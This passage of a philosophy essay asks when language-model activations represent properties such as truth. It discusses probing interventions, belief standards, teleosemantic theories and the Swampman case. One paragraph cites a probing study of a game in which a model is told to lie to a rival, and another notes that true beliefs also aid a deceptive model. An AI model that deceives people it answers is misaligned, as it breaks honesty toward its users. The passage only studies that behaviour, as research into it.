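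Because nobody can train a probe for every property, Harding recommends controlling for those that appear in some plausible explanation of the network's behaviour. Harding also recommends making the smallest change that works, to protect the other properties.

An ablate intervention is one that meets both conditions. On a given input, the network uses the information if such an intervention makes the output worse "in an expected way".

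### What counts as an expected change

Harding explains the last clause with an example from a referee. A model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If ablation changes these to 50% each, the model no longer distinguishes singular from plural, as the researcher expected. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the ablation has changed the tense and may have made the output worse, but the model still distinguishes singular from plural.

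The expected result also depends on the input. "Could" has the same form after singular and plural subjects, so ablation shouldn't harm the prediction of "could". If it does, Harding would take this as evidence that the intervention disturbed some other property, and so failed the control condition.

This clause requires knowing in advance how a property should affect the output. English grammar determines this for singular and plural, but there is no comparable rule for what a language model should do with information about truth.

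### Correcting a state

Activations that carry information about a property misrepresent it when the downstream system reads the wrong label from them.

To test for this, Harding defines a modify intervention, which moves the probes' answers towards some chosen set of probabilities q. For every successful stand-in g,

D_KL( q ‖ g(h′) ) < D_KL( q ‖ g(h) )

The control condition also applies here. An intervention is called correct when q is the true label. For "waltzes", q gives "noun" a probability of 100%. If the intervention raises a probe's probability for "noun" from 10% to 60%, the divergence falls from 3.3 bits to 0.7. The activations misrepresented the word if this correction also improves the output in an expected way, which here means that BERT must assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

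Harding points out that copying in the activations from another sentence instead, one where "waltzes" is clearly a noun, would assume that the network represented that sentence correctly, which is the sort of thing the test should establish.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts criteria close to Harding's for information and use but leaves out misrepresentation, which Harding included to explain failures. Yetman replies that a system can succeed with an inaccurate representation or fail with an accurate one. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly is good enough for a driver who stays on them, while someone who reads an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost.

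The highway map is not much of a problem for Harding, whose test concerns one input at a time, but the misread map is a bigger one. If a network's later layers systematically reverse what they read, correcting a false state will make the answer worse, so the test will not detect the error.

### How well real interventions meet the conditions

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tried six methods on BERT, using sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The verb has to agree with "boy", whatever the number of "keys". They trained separate probes to check each intervention, on sentences chosen so that the two nouns' numbers were statistically independent. Completeness, C, measured how fully the intervention changed the information about "boy", and selectivity, S, how well it preserved the information about "keys". They combined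 these into a reliability score:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

Each method involved a trade-off between completeness and selectivity, and none was reliable at every layer. Methods that removed the information were far less reliable than those that switched it to the opposite value.

This is awkward for Harding's framework, which tests whether a network uses information by removing it. But Canby and colleagues count a removal as complete only if the checking probe then gives every label the same probability, while Harding requires only that the probes become less certain. A method could therefore score badly on completeness and still meet the ablate condition. The trade-off with selectivity is a more serious problem, because Harding's tests also need the control condition.

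### Standards for belief-like states

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether a state works like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires a probe's readings to be mostly right on statements about which the model should have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. But accuracy on one set of statements may not carry over to another. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that scored well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

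Coherence requires the readings to be roughly consistent. If "Paris is in France" reads as true, "Paris is not in France" should read as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the reading. The readings should also extend to combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the readings shouldn't indicate high confidence both that it is even and that it is odd.

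Coherence rules out the possibility that a representation simply tracks how often people say a sentence. People often say that Paris is in France, and sometimes that Proust was a French author, but hardly anyone says both in one sentence. Coherence is less useful for ruling out a representation of what most people believe, because those beliefs are more consistent across such combinations. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves list being believed by most Westerners among the properties that could pass.

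Uniformity requires the same method of reading the state to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that not all language models have a consistent truth direction, and that having one is closely related to a model's capability. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic standard, because researchers would struggle to find or use a representation that took a different form for every subject. If researchers learned to predict where to look, a model that had failed the standard could meet it without changing. On a historical theory, a state's content would not depend on researchers' tools, though better tools could help them discover it.

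The last standard, use, requires the model to use the state as a belief when producing its output. Suppose a model has to choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for someone who wants to stay dry. If a researcher pushes its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should start recommending the newspaper. Most cases are harder to predict. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, true beliefs help both a model that aims to deceive and one that aims to tell the truth, but the two will produce very different text.

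None of these standards requires a model to have a particular history. Accuracy comes closest, because researchers have to consider the training data when deciding which truths the model should have learned, but they use the data only to choose a fair test.

Herrmann and Levinstein also considered a standard that does depend on the past, which would require reasonableness instead of accuracy. A model is reasonable if it draws well-supported conclusions from its evidence. A model trained on carefully chosen falsehoods could then have reasonable beliefs that were nearly all wrong. They rejected this standard because reasonableness is harder to test and because true beliefs do more to explain success. They left open whether a model's beliefs should also be stable over time. Testing for stability would involve comparing its beliefs at different moments, but not asking what training selected them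 for.

They have no separate standard for misrepresentation, which they call redundant for their purposes. A state that represents truth can misrepresent by marking a false statement as true. But this assumes that the state represents truth, which is in doubt in the five-senses case.

### What the experimenter supplies

Before running Harding's tests, an experimenter has to supply a task, a distribution of inputs, a set of property labels and a goodness measure.

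Harding deliberately stipulates the task. This approach resembles Shea's account of function, but Harding doesn't require training to have optimised the model for the task, and calls the resulting notion of representation "task-relative". This notion avoids the dispute over whether a language model's states are about the world independently of human interpretation. Harding argues that researchers need the tests either way. If they are, researchers still have to find out which features of the world the states represent. If they aren't, explanations that mention representations may still be useful, and researchers need a way to check them.

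Yetman thinks this makes the explanations too narrow. A map of Toronto explains how its owner can get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also between any two other points in the city. If a state represents a property only for one task, citing that representation doesn't explain what the system does on other tasks. Yetman accepts the restriction for Harding's practical purposes but not for a general account of representation.

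The amount of information a state carries about truth depends on the input distribution, because information is a statistical relation. Adding a thousand popular errors to a set of statements can change that amount even if the network stays the same. The form of the inputs matters too. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* fitted a truth probe to plain statements and then applied it to text in a chat format. The probe's direction still worked, but the readings shifted by a constant, so the paper compared differences between readings instead of the readings themselves.

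Labels can leave it unclear what a probe measures, just as training data can leave it unclear what training selected for. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which a model should tell an ally the true value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only to those cases could be measuring either. Adding cases with a rival separates the two. Jayabahu studied what probes can read, not what the model uses, but the same ambiguity affects interventions designed using a probe.

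*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that labels based on the facts may also be a poor guide to what a model has learned. If something never appeared in the training data, the model may not represent a statement about it as either true or false, yet a probe with only two labels must classify the statement as one or the other.

The goodness measure can be the training loss or another measure. The choice rarely matters for singular and plural verbs, because the grammatical form is usually also the common one, but it matters a great deal for popular errors, where the common answer is wrong.

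### A worked example with 1,000 statements

In an invented example, a researcher collects 1,000 statements. Of these, 475 are true and commonly asserted, and 475 are false and rarely asserted, so truth and common assertion agree for 950 of them. The other 50 are 25 popular falsehoods, such as the story that Einstein failed maths at school, and 25 truths that most people deny.

One activation in the network, x, is +1 for a commonly asserted statement and −1 for any other. When x is +1, the later layers give the answer TRUE a probability of 90%. When x is −1, they give it 10%, and if x is set to 0, they give it 50%. The model therefore gives the higher probability to the popular answer on all 50 statements where truth and common assertion differ.

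A probe for truth can score 95% by reading x. If it gives its predicted label a probability of 95% each time, its average loss is 0.29 bits. Half the statements are true, so the state carries about 0.71 bits of information about truth, where the maximum is 1. The state passes the information test unless the researcher has set a strict threshold.

If the researcher doesn't control for common assertion, the network seems to use information about truth whether the researcher counts true answers or the answers typical text would give as correct. Setting x to 0 makes every answer a coin toss, which raises the model's average loss to 1 bit, from 0.31 bits under the first scoring rule and 0.15 bits under the second.

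Now take the statement about Einstein. Here x is +1, so the truth probe gives the correct label, "false", a probability of only 5%. Changing x to −1 raises this to 95%, and the divergence from the correct label falls from 4.3 bits to 0.07. This table gives the loss on the model's answer, in bits, where lower is better:

| What counts as a good answer | Original state (x = +1) | Information removed (x = 0) | Pushed towards truth (x = −1) |
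|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 3.32 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| The answer in typical text | 0.15 | 1.00 | 3.32 |

Pushing the state towards truth makes the output more truthful but less like typical text. The original state therefore misrepresented the statement's truth if good output means true answers, but not if it means typical text. The verdict changes in this way for all 50 statements, although the network and the intervention stay the same.

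Harding's "in an expected way" clause doesn't prevent this, because the answer moves from TRUE towards FALSE, as someone who thinks x represents truth would expect.

The strict control condition does block the verdict. It requires the researcher to change what the truth probes read while leaving probes for common assertion almost unchanged. That is impossible in this network because both kinds of probe read the same number, x. If changing x takes a probe for common assertion from 99% confident to 99% confident of the opposite, the divergence is about 6.5 bits, but the condition requires it to be close to zero. Setting x to 0 also fails, because the divergence is still about 0.9 bits. No ablate or correct intervention for truth therefore exists here, so the researcher has shown neither that the network uses information about truth nor that it misrepresents truth.

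The same obstacle can block the conclusion that x represents common assertion, since changing x to test for common assertion disturbs the truth probe. Whether it does depends on how much average loss a successful probe is allowed. If the loss must be below 0.2 bits, the truth probe fails and the researcher doesn't need to control for truth. If the limit is 0.3 bits, both probes succeed and neither property can be tested separately from the other. Harding allows that when researchers can't change either of two correlated properties without the other, it may be genuinely indeterminate which one the activations represent.

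Choosing different statements would help, and Harding suggests looking for inputs on which the properties are no longer correlated. The 50 disputed statements aren't enough, because truth and common assertion are exact opposites there, so a probe for one is just a reversed probe for the other. But if the researcher adds 25 statements that are true and commonly asserted and 25 that are neither, then among all 100, knowing whether a statement is commonly asserted doesn't help predict whether it is true. A truth probe that reads x now scores 50%, which is chance, while a probe for common assertion still scores 100%.

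This is good evidence that x tracks common assertion. Researchers still need a goodness measure, though, even in a network where the strict control condition is easy to meet. Suppose a second network has separate activations for truth and common assertion, and its later layers use both. If the activation for truth is wrong about Einstein, a researcher can correct it without changing the activation for common assertion. The network then becomes more likely to answer FALSE, which is better if the researcher scores true answers but worse if the researcher scores typical text.

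## Whether the tests change the theory they are meant to apply

A researcher who corrects the Einstein state and gets better answers may report that the network misrepresented something. This could mean that training gave the state a function that the state failed to perform, that the state departed from its present role in the network, or only that it hurt performance on a task the researcher chose. The word "representation" makes these claims easy to confuse.

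### Three things the word can mean

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts philosophers', neuroscientists' and computer scientists' uses of the word "representation" into three levels. At Level 1, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Machine-learning researchers often use the word this way. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that if mental representation is just carrying information, nothing special stops language models from representing the world.

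Level 1 cannot account for misrepresentation. Someone who puts on glasses that flip what they see may reach left for a cup on their right. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is, but its states carry as much information about the cup as before.

At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or in a format the system could use. Suppose electrical outlets and faces cause the same activity in a brain area. At Level 1, the activity represents "face or outlet" and is never wrong. At Level 2, the response to an outlet is a mistake if the area's task is to identify other people. But the researcher has to assume that this is the task, and Baker and colleagues concede that Level 2 offers no way to settle disagreements about tasks.

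Level 3 requires the system to use the state. For example, intervening on a brain area called MT can change a monkey's judgement of which way a field of dots is moving. A state elsewhere that carries the same information but has no effect on the judgement doesn't meet this requirement.

Level 3 includes both Harding's tests and theories like Millikan's, because some researchers at this level also require the state's causal role to have a history of selection. Two people can therefore agree that a network uses a state and that representation requires use, but disagree about whether the state represents anything.

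Baker and colleagues also informally polled people at a 2024 conference about the level at which they think about representations and the level at which they publish. Some said they think at a higher level than they publish, and nobody said the reverse. The sample was small, but the answers suggest that a probe result can turn into a claim about content because the author already has the stronger notion in mind.

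Baker and colleagues hold that researchers at different levels use different methods for different purposes and needn't be disagreeing. That seems right for two laboratories with different questions, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a model is wrong about Einstein.

### What a passed test could establish

Suppose a network's activations pass all of Harding's tests for some property. If content depends on history, passing them is evidence that training selected the activations for carrying information about that property. On this view, history still sets the standard of error, narrows down the content and explains why the activations are there.

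How good the evidence is depends on how often states that training did not select also pass. If S is the hypothesis that training selected the state for carrying this information, then

P(S | pass) / P(not S | pass) = [P(S) / P(not S)] × [P(pass | S) / P(pass | not S)]

As an invented example, suppose S has a 50% probability before the test, and 90% of selected states pass. If 30% of unselected states also pass, a pass raises the probability of S to 75%. If 80% of unselected states pass, a pass raises it only to 53%. Researchers can find these percentages only by running the tests on networks whose history they already know.

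Researchers who treat a pass as evidence of what training selected also have less freedom in how they score the output. Harding stipulates the task, but these researchers have to score the output as training did. Their goodness measure is therefore a hypothesis about past training, and it can be wrong. Pre-training and fine-tuning reward different things, so before calling the Einstein state an error, a researcher has to find out which of them built or kept it.

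A bolder researcher could say that having the content is just passing the tests. Yetman's theory is close to this. On that theory, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient, and none of them concerns the past.

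Present use, like selection history, can help narrow down what a representation is about. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but its owner does nothing related to ink, so on Yetman's account the map doesn't represent the ink. Present use can even distinguish properties that selection history can't, such as being true and being commonly asserted, when the two always coincided in a network's training data.

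Under this definition, any systematic mistake can count as a correct representation of something else. If the activations follow common assertion, then they represent common assertion, and they are correct about Einstein. If they are wrong about medieval Georgian law, perhaps they represent "true, except about medieval Georgian law", which is the same problem as the frog's "fly or bee". A rule that prefers simpler contents would block the Georgian case, but common assertion is hardly more complicated than truth, so the rule doesn't make the Einstein case an error. Only mistakes with no pattern are sure to remain mistakes.

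The definition also no longer explains why the state exists, though that may not matter much. Shea describes explanations that rely on internal states that have exploitable relations to the world and interact to perform a task or function. He says we can *also* explain how natural selection and learning produce such systems. A theory of content could omit that second explanation, but it has to account for error, since a state that could never be wrong would have no content.

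Harding's own notion of representation is more modest than this definition because it is relative to a task. It does not use history. The goodness measure sets the standard of error, the researcher's labels and controls narrow down the content, and nobody tries to explain why the state is there.

The task-relative notion of error is adequate for repairing a model. A company that wants true answers can score answers for truth, find the states that get in the way and change them. But if two researchers score the answers differently, one can call a state wrong and the other can call it right without contradiction. In the same way, a potato farmer who calls a field too wet doesn't contradict a rice farmer who calls it fine. So the task-relative notion can't support the claim that a model is wrong by a standard independent of the researcher, which teleosemantics was meant to explain.

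Only treating a pass as evidence leaves the historical theory unchanged. Defining representation as passing the test replaces that theory. The task-relative notion of representation doesn't compete with the historical theory, as long as people keep naming the task when they report results.

### Can a historical theory adopt the tests?

Harding calls the criteria building blocks, not necessary and sufficient conditions, but adds in a footnote that this disclaimer is mainly for philosophers. In practice, Harding says, language researchers can treat the criteria as "crudely necessary and sufficient" in a wide range of experiments. This is sensible practical advice, but a researcher who follows it comes close to adopting the criteria as a definition of representation.

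The building-block claim works well for information and use. A follower of Millikan can accept both criteria and add that training must have selected the activations for this use. The misrepresentation criterion is harder to combine with history because it already contains a standard of error. If someone adds the history condition but still stipulates the task, a state could get its function from one measure and its errors from another. For example, training might have selected the state for helping to predict text, while the researcher calls it wrong because it lowers the score on a truthfulness exam. To avoid this, selection history must also determine the task, which Harding's framework permits.

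Neander's theory is a harder case. Harding notes that theorists like Neander will usually deny that an uncooperative environment causes misrepresentation. When a healthy frog snaps at a pellet, its signal fails the test if the label is "fly", because changing the signal to "no fly" would save the frog a wasted snap. Neander could reply that the label should be "small, dark, moving thing". The signal would then need no correction, and the test's result would match her theory's.

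But then the label came from her theory before anyone ran the test, so the test could not help decide between "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing". Harding's claim therefore holds for the history condition only in the sense that a historical theory can use the tests if it first supplies the task and the labels. Supplying them was much of the reason for having the theory.

### Functions without a past

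Some philosophers have dropped history openly, which means they have to find the standard of error somewhere else.

Robert Cummins gave the classic account of causal-role functions in a 1975 paper, *Functional Analysis*. On this account, an analysis explains a system's capacity by what the system's parts can do, and a part's function is the ability that the explanation relies on. The heart functions as a pump in an explanation of how blood circulates, and as a noise-maker in an explanation of how a stethoscope can reveal an illness. Critics object that this gives things far too many functions. Cummins can answer that some analyses explain more than others, and that the best ones explain a sophisticated capacity by parts with much simpler abilities.

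Cummins's paper is about function, but its account extends easily to content. A state represents a property if, in a good analysis of what the network can do, the state's role is to carry information about that property to later layers. A pattern of activations can have this role across thousands of sentences and still give later layers wrong information about "waltzes".

The investigator's description of the capacity determines whether the network makes an error when it rejects the sentence about waltzes. If the capacity is whatever the network in fact does, the rejection is part of it, and nothing has gone wrong. If the capacity is judging grammar correctly, the network has failed, but only because the investigator described the capacity in a way that the network doesn't fully meet.

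In *Teleosemantics without Etiology* (2022), Nanay says that everyone in the teleosemantic literature has relied on etiological functions, and proposes replacing them and applying teleosemantics more narrowly. On the modal theory Nanay put forward in 2010, functions depend on what would happen in situations only slightly different from the actual one. Roughly, an organ has the function of doing something if, in the closest situations where it does that thing, doing it helps the organism survive and reproduce. A damaged heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because pumping would help.

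This gives a standard of error without any history, and it is similar in form to Harding's test for misrepresentation, which checks whether the output would improve if the state were correct. A researcher who intervenes on the activations creates one of Nanay's nearby situations and observes the result. However, a network doesn't survive and reproduce as an animal does. If someone substitutes a goodness measure for fitness, the standard of error again depends on who picks the measure.

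One objection to the modal theory is that nearly every part of an animal would help if it did something it doesn't do. A human nose that detected carbon monoxide would save lives, but detecting carbon monoxide isn't a function of noses. The theory therefore needs a criterion for which situations are close enough to count. Nanay had argued that historical theories have their own problem, because they require identifying which past items were hearts, and people usually classify organs by their functions. After Neander and Alex Rosenberg replied, Nanay defended the view that the functions we attribute to a trait depend on the explanatory context, which brings the modal theory closer to Cummins's.

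Gualtiero Piccinini, partly in work with Corey Maley, explains functions as the regular contributions that parts make to an organism's goals, such as survival. A heart malfunctions when it fails to do what hearts regularly do for those goals. The parts of an artefact have functions because they regularly contribute to the goals of the people who make or use it. On this account, a state in a language model could be in error because it fails to do what it regularly does for users.

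The main objection to making a model's content depend on its users' goals is that users want different things. A fact-checker wants to know whether Einstein failed maths, while a novelist may want a character to repeat the story as people usually tell it. The model's content could therefore change when its users change, even if every weight stayed the same. Animals don't have this problem to the same degree, because they need to survive regardless of what anyone else wants from them.

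### Content from future corrections

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, bases content on how a system would correct itself. Suppose an animal takes a plastic decoy for a duck. It predicts quacking and feathers, and when neither appears, it revises its duck representation, perhaps by giving more weight to quacking. If such revisions would make the representation track ducks increasingly well, the representation is already about ducks, and the animal was wrong about the decoy. More precisely, a representation's content is the property that it would likely come to track better in its environment if "(properly functioning) error-correction learning" changed it at all.

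When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger at the zoo, she called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so neither her past nor her present ability to tell animals apart singles out cats. On this theory, she was mistakenly representing the tiger as a cat, because she was likely to learn the difference. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets, however often they turn out not to be food, has no content of this kind, though it may have a simpler kind.

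The theory can look circular, because content seems to depend on errors, which in turn seem to depend on content. Buckner replies that an animal can detect an error by comparing what it predicted with what it perceives. It can notice that an expected quack is missing without knowing what its representation will end up tracking. A revision also isn't correct just because the animal made it, since a bad revision leads to more failed predictions and so to further revisions.

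Buckner's account still depends partly on history, because it uses simpler contents, such as quacking and feathers, that come from evolution or basic learning. The phrase "properly functioning" also needs explaining. If it means working as evolution selected the learning system to work, the definition again includes history.

Pre-training suits the theory quite well, because the network predicts the next token and the text shows whether it was right, so nobody has to label anything. Buckner doesn't want to rely on supervised learning, where an outside signal gives the right answer, because the supervisor then decides what counts as correct, which a theory of content should explain. Human ratings of answers raise the same worry.

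A network that has finished training presents a bigger problem. Its weights are fixed, so it could repeat the Einstein story a million times without revising anything. Taken strictly, the theory gives it no forward-looking content. The words "if it is revised at all" might let us consider what would happen if training resumed, but that depends on the new training data. Inspirational anecdotes might push the state towards what people commonly assert, while careful biographies might push it towards the truth. The network's developers choose this data, whereas a wild animal's surroundings mostly settle what it will learn from. The same frozen network could therefore have either content, depending on which data its developers planned to use.

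Buckner shows how experiments can bear on forward-looking content. In one experiment, ravens learned to watch through a peephole as an experimenter hid food, and then to steal it. Later, when they hid their own food near an open peephole with recorded raven sounds playing behind it, they guarded the food as though another raven could see them. They had never hidden food near a peephole before, and they had no other raven's gaze to follow. Buckner concludes that ravens represent seeing, and not just the direction of another bird's gaze.

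The comparable experiment on a network would be to give it evidence of its mistakes, let it learn, and see what its states come to track. Present-moment tests don't change the weights, so they are a poor fit for Buckner's theory.

The tests fit Cummins's theory best. In both cases, the investigator chooses a capacity and finds out what a component contributes to it, and the answer can change with the capacity. The test for misrepresentation has the same form as Nanay's theory, since both depend on what would happen if the state were different. But Nanay ties functions to fitness, which doesn't depend on the investigator, and the tests have no equivalent. Piccinini's theory would fit if the goodness measure always recorded what users regularly want from the model, but Harding also permits other measures, such as the training loss.

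### When selection and use come apart

A state that training selected and that the network still uses satisfies most of these theories. The theories differ on states that meet only one of these conditions.

A language model can learn a task from its prompt alone, without any change to its weights. In an experiment that Yetman describes, Patel and Pavlick gave a model sixty examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, then asked it to name new codes. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time. In another condition, they changed each code's usual name but preserved the relations between colours, as if they had rotated the whole colour space. The model did about as well, at 36%, compared with 13% when they shuffled the names at random.

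These results concern only the model's answers. But suppose that some of its activations track positions in the rotated colour space, and that later layers use them to choose a name. The rotated pairings probably did not appear in training, so the later layers would be using activations that presumably no update had selected for tracking those positions.

The table gives each theory's verdict on whether a state represents a property Z. In every cell, the state carries information about Z.

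| | Later layers use the state now | Later layers don't use it now |
|---|---|---|
| Training selected it for carrying information about Z | Example: a truth direction that training built and later layers still read. Historical: yes. Causal-role: yes. Modal: yes, if using it helps. Goal-contribution: yes, if it regularly helps users. Forward-looking: only if more training would make it track Z better. | Example: a leftover from pre-training. Historical: yes, unless only recent selection counts. Causal-role: no. Modal: no, unless passing the information on would help. Goal-contribution: no. Forward-looking: only if more training would bring it back into use and make it track Z better. |
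| Training did not select it for this | Example: a task learned only from the prompt. Historical: no, unless the function derives from a selected mechanism. Causal-role: yes. Modal: yes, if using it helps. Goal-contribution: doubtful, since help in one conversation isn't regular. Forward-looking: doubtful, since the weights don't change. | Example: information about a statement's length that is only a by-product. Historical: no. Causal-role: no. Modal: no, unless passing the information on would help. Goal-contribution: no. Forward-looking: no, unless more training would take it up and make it track Z better. |

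A state in the left column can pass Harding's test for use, whatever its history, and a state in the right column fails. Someone who treats the tests as evidence of selection will therefore be wrong about the leftover and the task learned from the prompt, but not about the other two examples.

The leftover state is awkward for historical theories. No later layer uses it, so someone explaining why the model gave a certain answer can ignore it, and it seems odd to insist that it still has a content. Millikan could reply that a beaver's slap still means danger when no other beaver is close enough to hear it. This reply is more persuasive for one unheard slap than for a signal that no beaver would ever respond to again. Defenders of theories that require recent selection could say that such a signal has lost its function.

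The task learned from the prompt looks like a harder case for a historical theory, because the model seems to have just learned something and the theory seems to deny that the resulting state is about anything. Harding says it's unclear whether this kind of learning counts as a stabilising process of the sort Shea requires. But Millikan can include it, because she allows a new state to derive its function from the mechanism that produced it. For example, evolution selected the chameleon's skin for matching whatever the animal is sitting on, so a pattern that no chameleon has ever displayed can have the function of matching a particular branch.

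Similarly, training may have selected a general mechanism for picking up patterns from a prompt, and the state for the rotated colours could get its function from that mechanism. The historical theory would then imply the more natural verdict, but this depends on a claim about what training selected the mechanism for. A test showing that the network uses the new state would not establish that claim.

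## Swampman and networks with identical weights

When a model picks up rotated colour names from its prompt, the new state might derive a function from the trained mechanism behind it. In 1987 Donald Davidson described a creature with no history of training or selection. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. This replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

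Davidson thought Swampman couldn't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and didn't see how Swampman could mean anything by his words or have any thoughts. Critics of teleosemantics instead use the story to argue that thoughts don't need a history of selection or learning. They say Swampman obviously has thoughts about the world, even though neither selection nor learning gave him any of them.

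Papineau (2022) defends the historical theory, but in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* he finds it odd to deny that his own swamp double could represent the wetness of the water it is standing in. He allows that the double might be unable to think about Papineau's wife Rose or Nelson's Column, since it has had no contact with either.

### Kinds held together by history

Ruth Millikan told a similar story in 1984 and agreed that the double would have no beliefs. Davidson's concern was that Swampman had learned nothing, while hers was mainly that he had no evolutionary past. *On Swampkinds* (1996) gives her fuller defence, which starts from the claim that sciences need to study real kinds, groups whose members resemble each other for a good reason. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs get their genes from a common stock and selection keeps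 removing harmful mutations.

Swampman and Davidson also form a real but tiny kind, because they have the same inner constitution. Someone studying Swampman could work out that Davidson speaks French with an accent, which no amount of research on other people would reveal. You and Swampman each belong to a kind with Davidson, but that doesn't put the two of you in a kind together. Millikan argues that no science could cover both of you unless it covered every other physical object too. Human beliefs form a kind in the same way that humans do, so Swampman has no beliefs.

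This argument works better for human psychology than for representation in general. A language model isn't descended from human beings either, so if shared ancestry is what unites beliefs, we have no more reason to attribute beliefs to it than to Swampman.

Karen Neander replied that biologists decide what belongs to a species, and that their definition excludes Swampman. Lalor (1998) reports in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* that she thought he could at best acquire "replica-beliefs" through replica-learning. Millikan objects that deferring to biologists isn't enough, because the two sides might only be using a word differently.

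The dispute is about more than words if history supplies a standard of error. In one of Lalor's examples, a clot blocks a man's coronary artery, and at that moment his swamp double appears, clutching its chest. The man's heart is failing. The double's heart moves in the same way, but it doesn't descend from earlier hearts that could give it a function, so on the historical theory nothing is wrong with it. Lalor accepts this about the first instant, but thinks a single act, such as following a fly with his eyes while trying to shoo it away, could be enough to give Swampman's states content.

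Millikan asks which possible situations are supposed to count if Swampman's dispositions, rather than his history, determine what his states mean. Rabbits would cause a certain state in him, but so would mechanical rabbits at a Disneyland testing ground, or lookalikes on a distant planet if someone took him there. To say that the state means "rabbit", we need some notion of normal conditions that excludes the other cases, and Swampman has no past that could provide one. Harding's tests raise the same problem when a researcher has to choose the inputs, because a network's weights determine how it would respond to any text but not which texts matter.

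### Water that isn't H₂O

In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* (2001), Papineau compared the historical theory with the discovery that water is H₂O. People first identified water by how it looks and tastes, and chemists later discovered what it was. An imaginary liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes the same doesn't refute the chemists, because they were describing actual water. Papineau takes teleosemantics to be a similar claim, that in the actual world the states that play the role of beliefs are states with a history of selection, so an imaginary being like Swampman isn't a counterexample.

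Papineau had told people to give up their intuitions about Swampman for the sake of a good theory. Then a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople and eat them. It clearly wouldn't be. Papineau concluded that we care whether something plays the role of a belief, not what fills that role, just as someone dying of thirst would happily drink XYZ. On this view he needn't deny that Swampman has beliefs. Whether Swampman has them depends on how we use the word "belief" when we talk about imaginary situations.

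Papineau accepts that this defence leaves the theory open to refutation by actual cases. Chemists can treat a few real oddities, such as heavy water, as exceptions. But if the world contained many Swamppeople, many states that play the role of beliefs would have no history of selection, and the theory would be false. Nobody expects to meet a Swampman, but engineers make neural networks in many ways, and the resulting networks are actual cases.

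Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that dismissing Swampman as fictitious doesn't answer the objection, because one can make it without a fictitious creature. Real organisms have new traits that selection hasn't yet acted on. But defenders of teleosemantics can usually find an older, selected mechanism from which such a trait might derive its function, as they can for the rotated colours.

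Peter Schulte raised a different objection to the comparison. Water is the liquid that covers 71% of the Earth, but that isn't what makes it water. Being H₂O explains how water behaves, whereas a state's past doesn't seem to explain what the state does now, since Swampman's states do the same things without a past.

In his 2022 reply, Papineau says that Schulte is asking for an explanation of the wrong thing. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all catch insects in flight, and they share acute senses, an ability to swoop, and large mouths or beaks. Each animal's structure explains how it flies, but similar selection pressures explain why these features keep occurring together. Papineau thinks representational systems are alike for the same reason. Systems that evolved separately in many animals recognise the same object from different angles, build on intermediate results such as edges, and improve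 through learning. This fills the gap in Millikan's argument, because members of a kind that results from similar selection pressures needn't share an ancestor. A trained network could belong to this kind if training is enough like natural selection, though Papineau's examples are all animals.

### Refusing the question

Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, doesn't think the Swampman case deserves an answer. If a cow gave birth to something that matched a shark atom for atom, a biologist would think that asking whether it was a shark was a laboured joke. Dennett makes the same point about magnets, which attract iron and also have a certain internal alignment of atoms. If physicists found a thing with only one of these properties, they would need to repair their theory, and could decide later whether to call the thing a magnet.

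That attitude is sensible for magnets but less helpful for software, because copying a file creates something with an old structure and a new origin without contradicting any theory.

Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, agrees with Papineau and Millikan that Swampman isn't a counterexample, because nobody has shown that he really is an example of representation. But Richmond thinks Swampman can still show which facts scientific explanations rely on, much as cardboard cutouts help researchers find out what makes a frog snap. The cutouts show which features of real prey the frog relies on, even though they aren't prey themselves.

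Suppose Davidson goes to one laboratory and Swampman to another, and neither laboratory knows which of them it has. Each group scans its subject's brain, times his responses and builds models of his memory and navigation. Richmond sees no way in which the group studying Swampman would do worse. If explanations that mention representations succeed equally well without a history of selection, then they don't depend on one, and a notion of representation meant to serve those explanations should leave history out.

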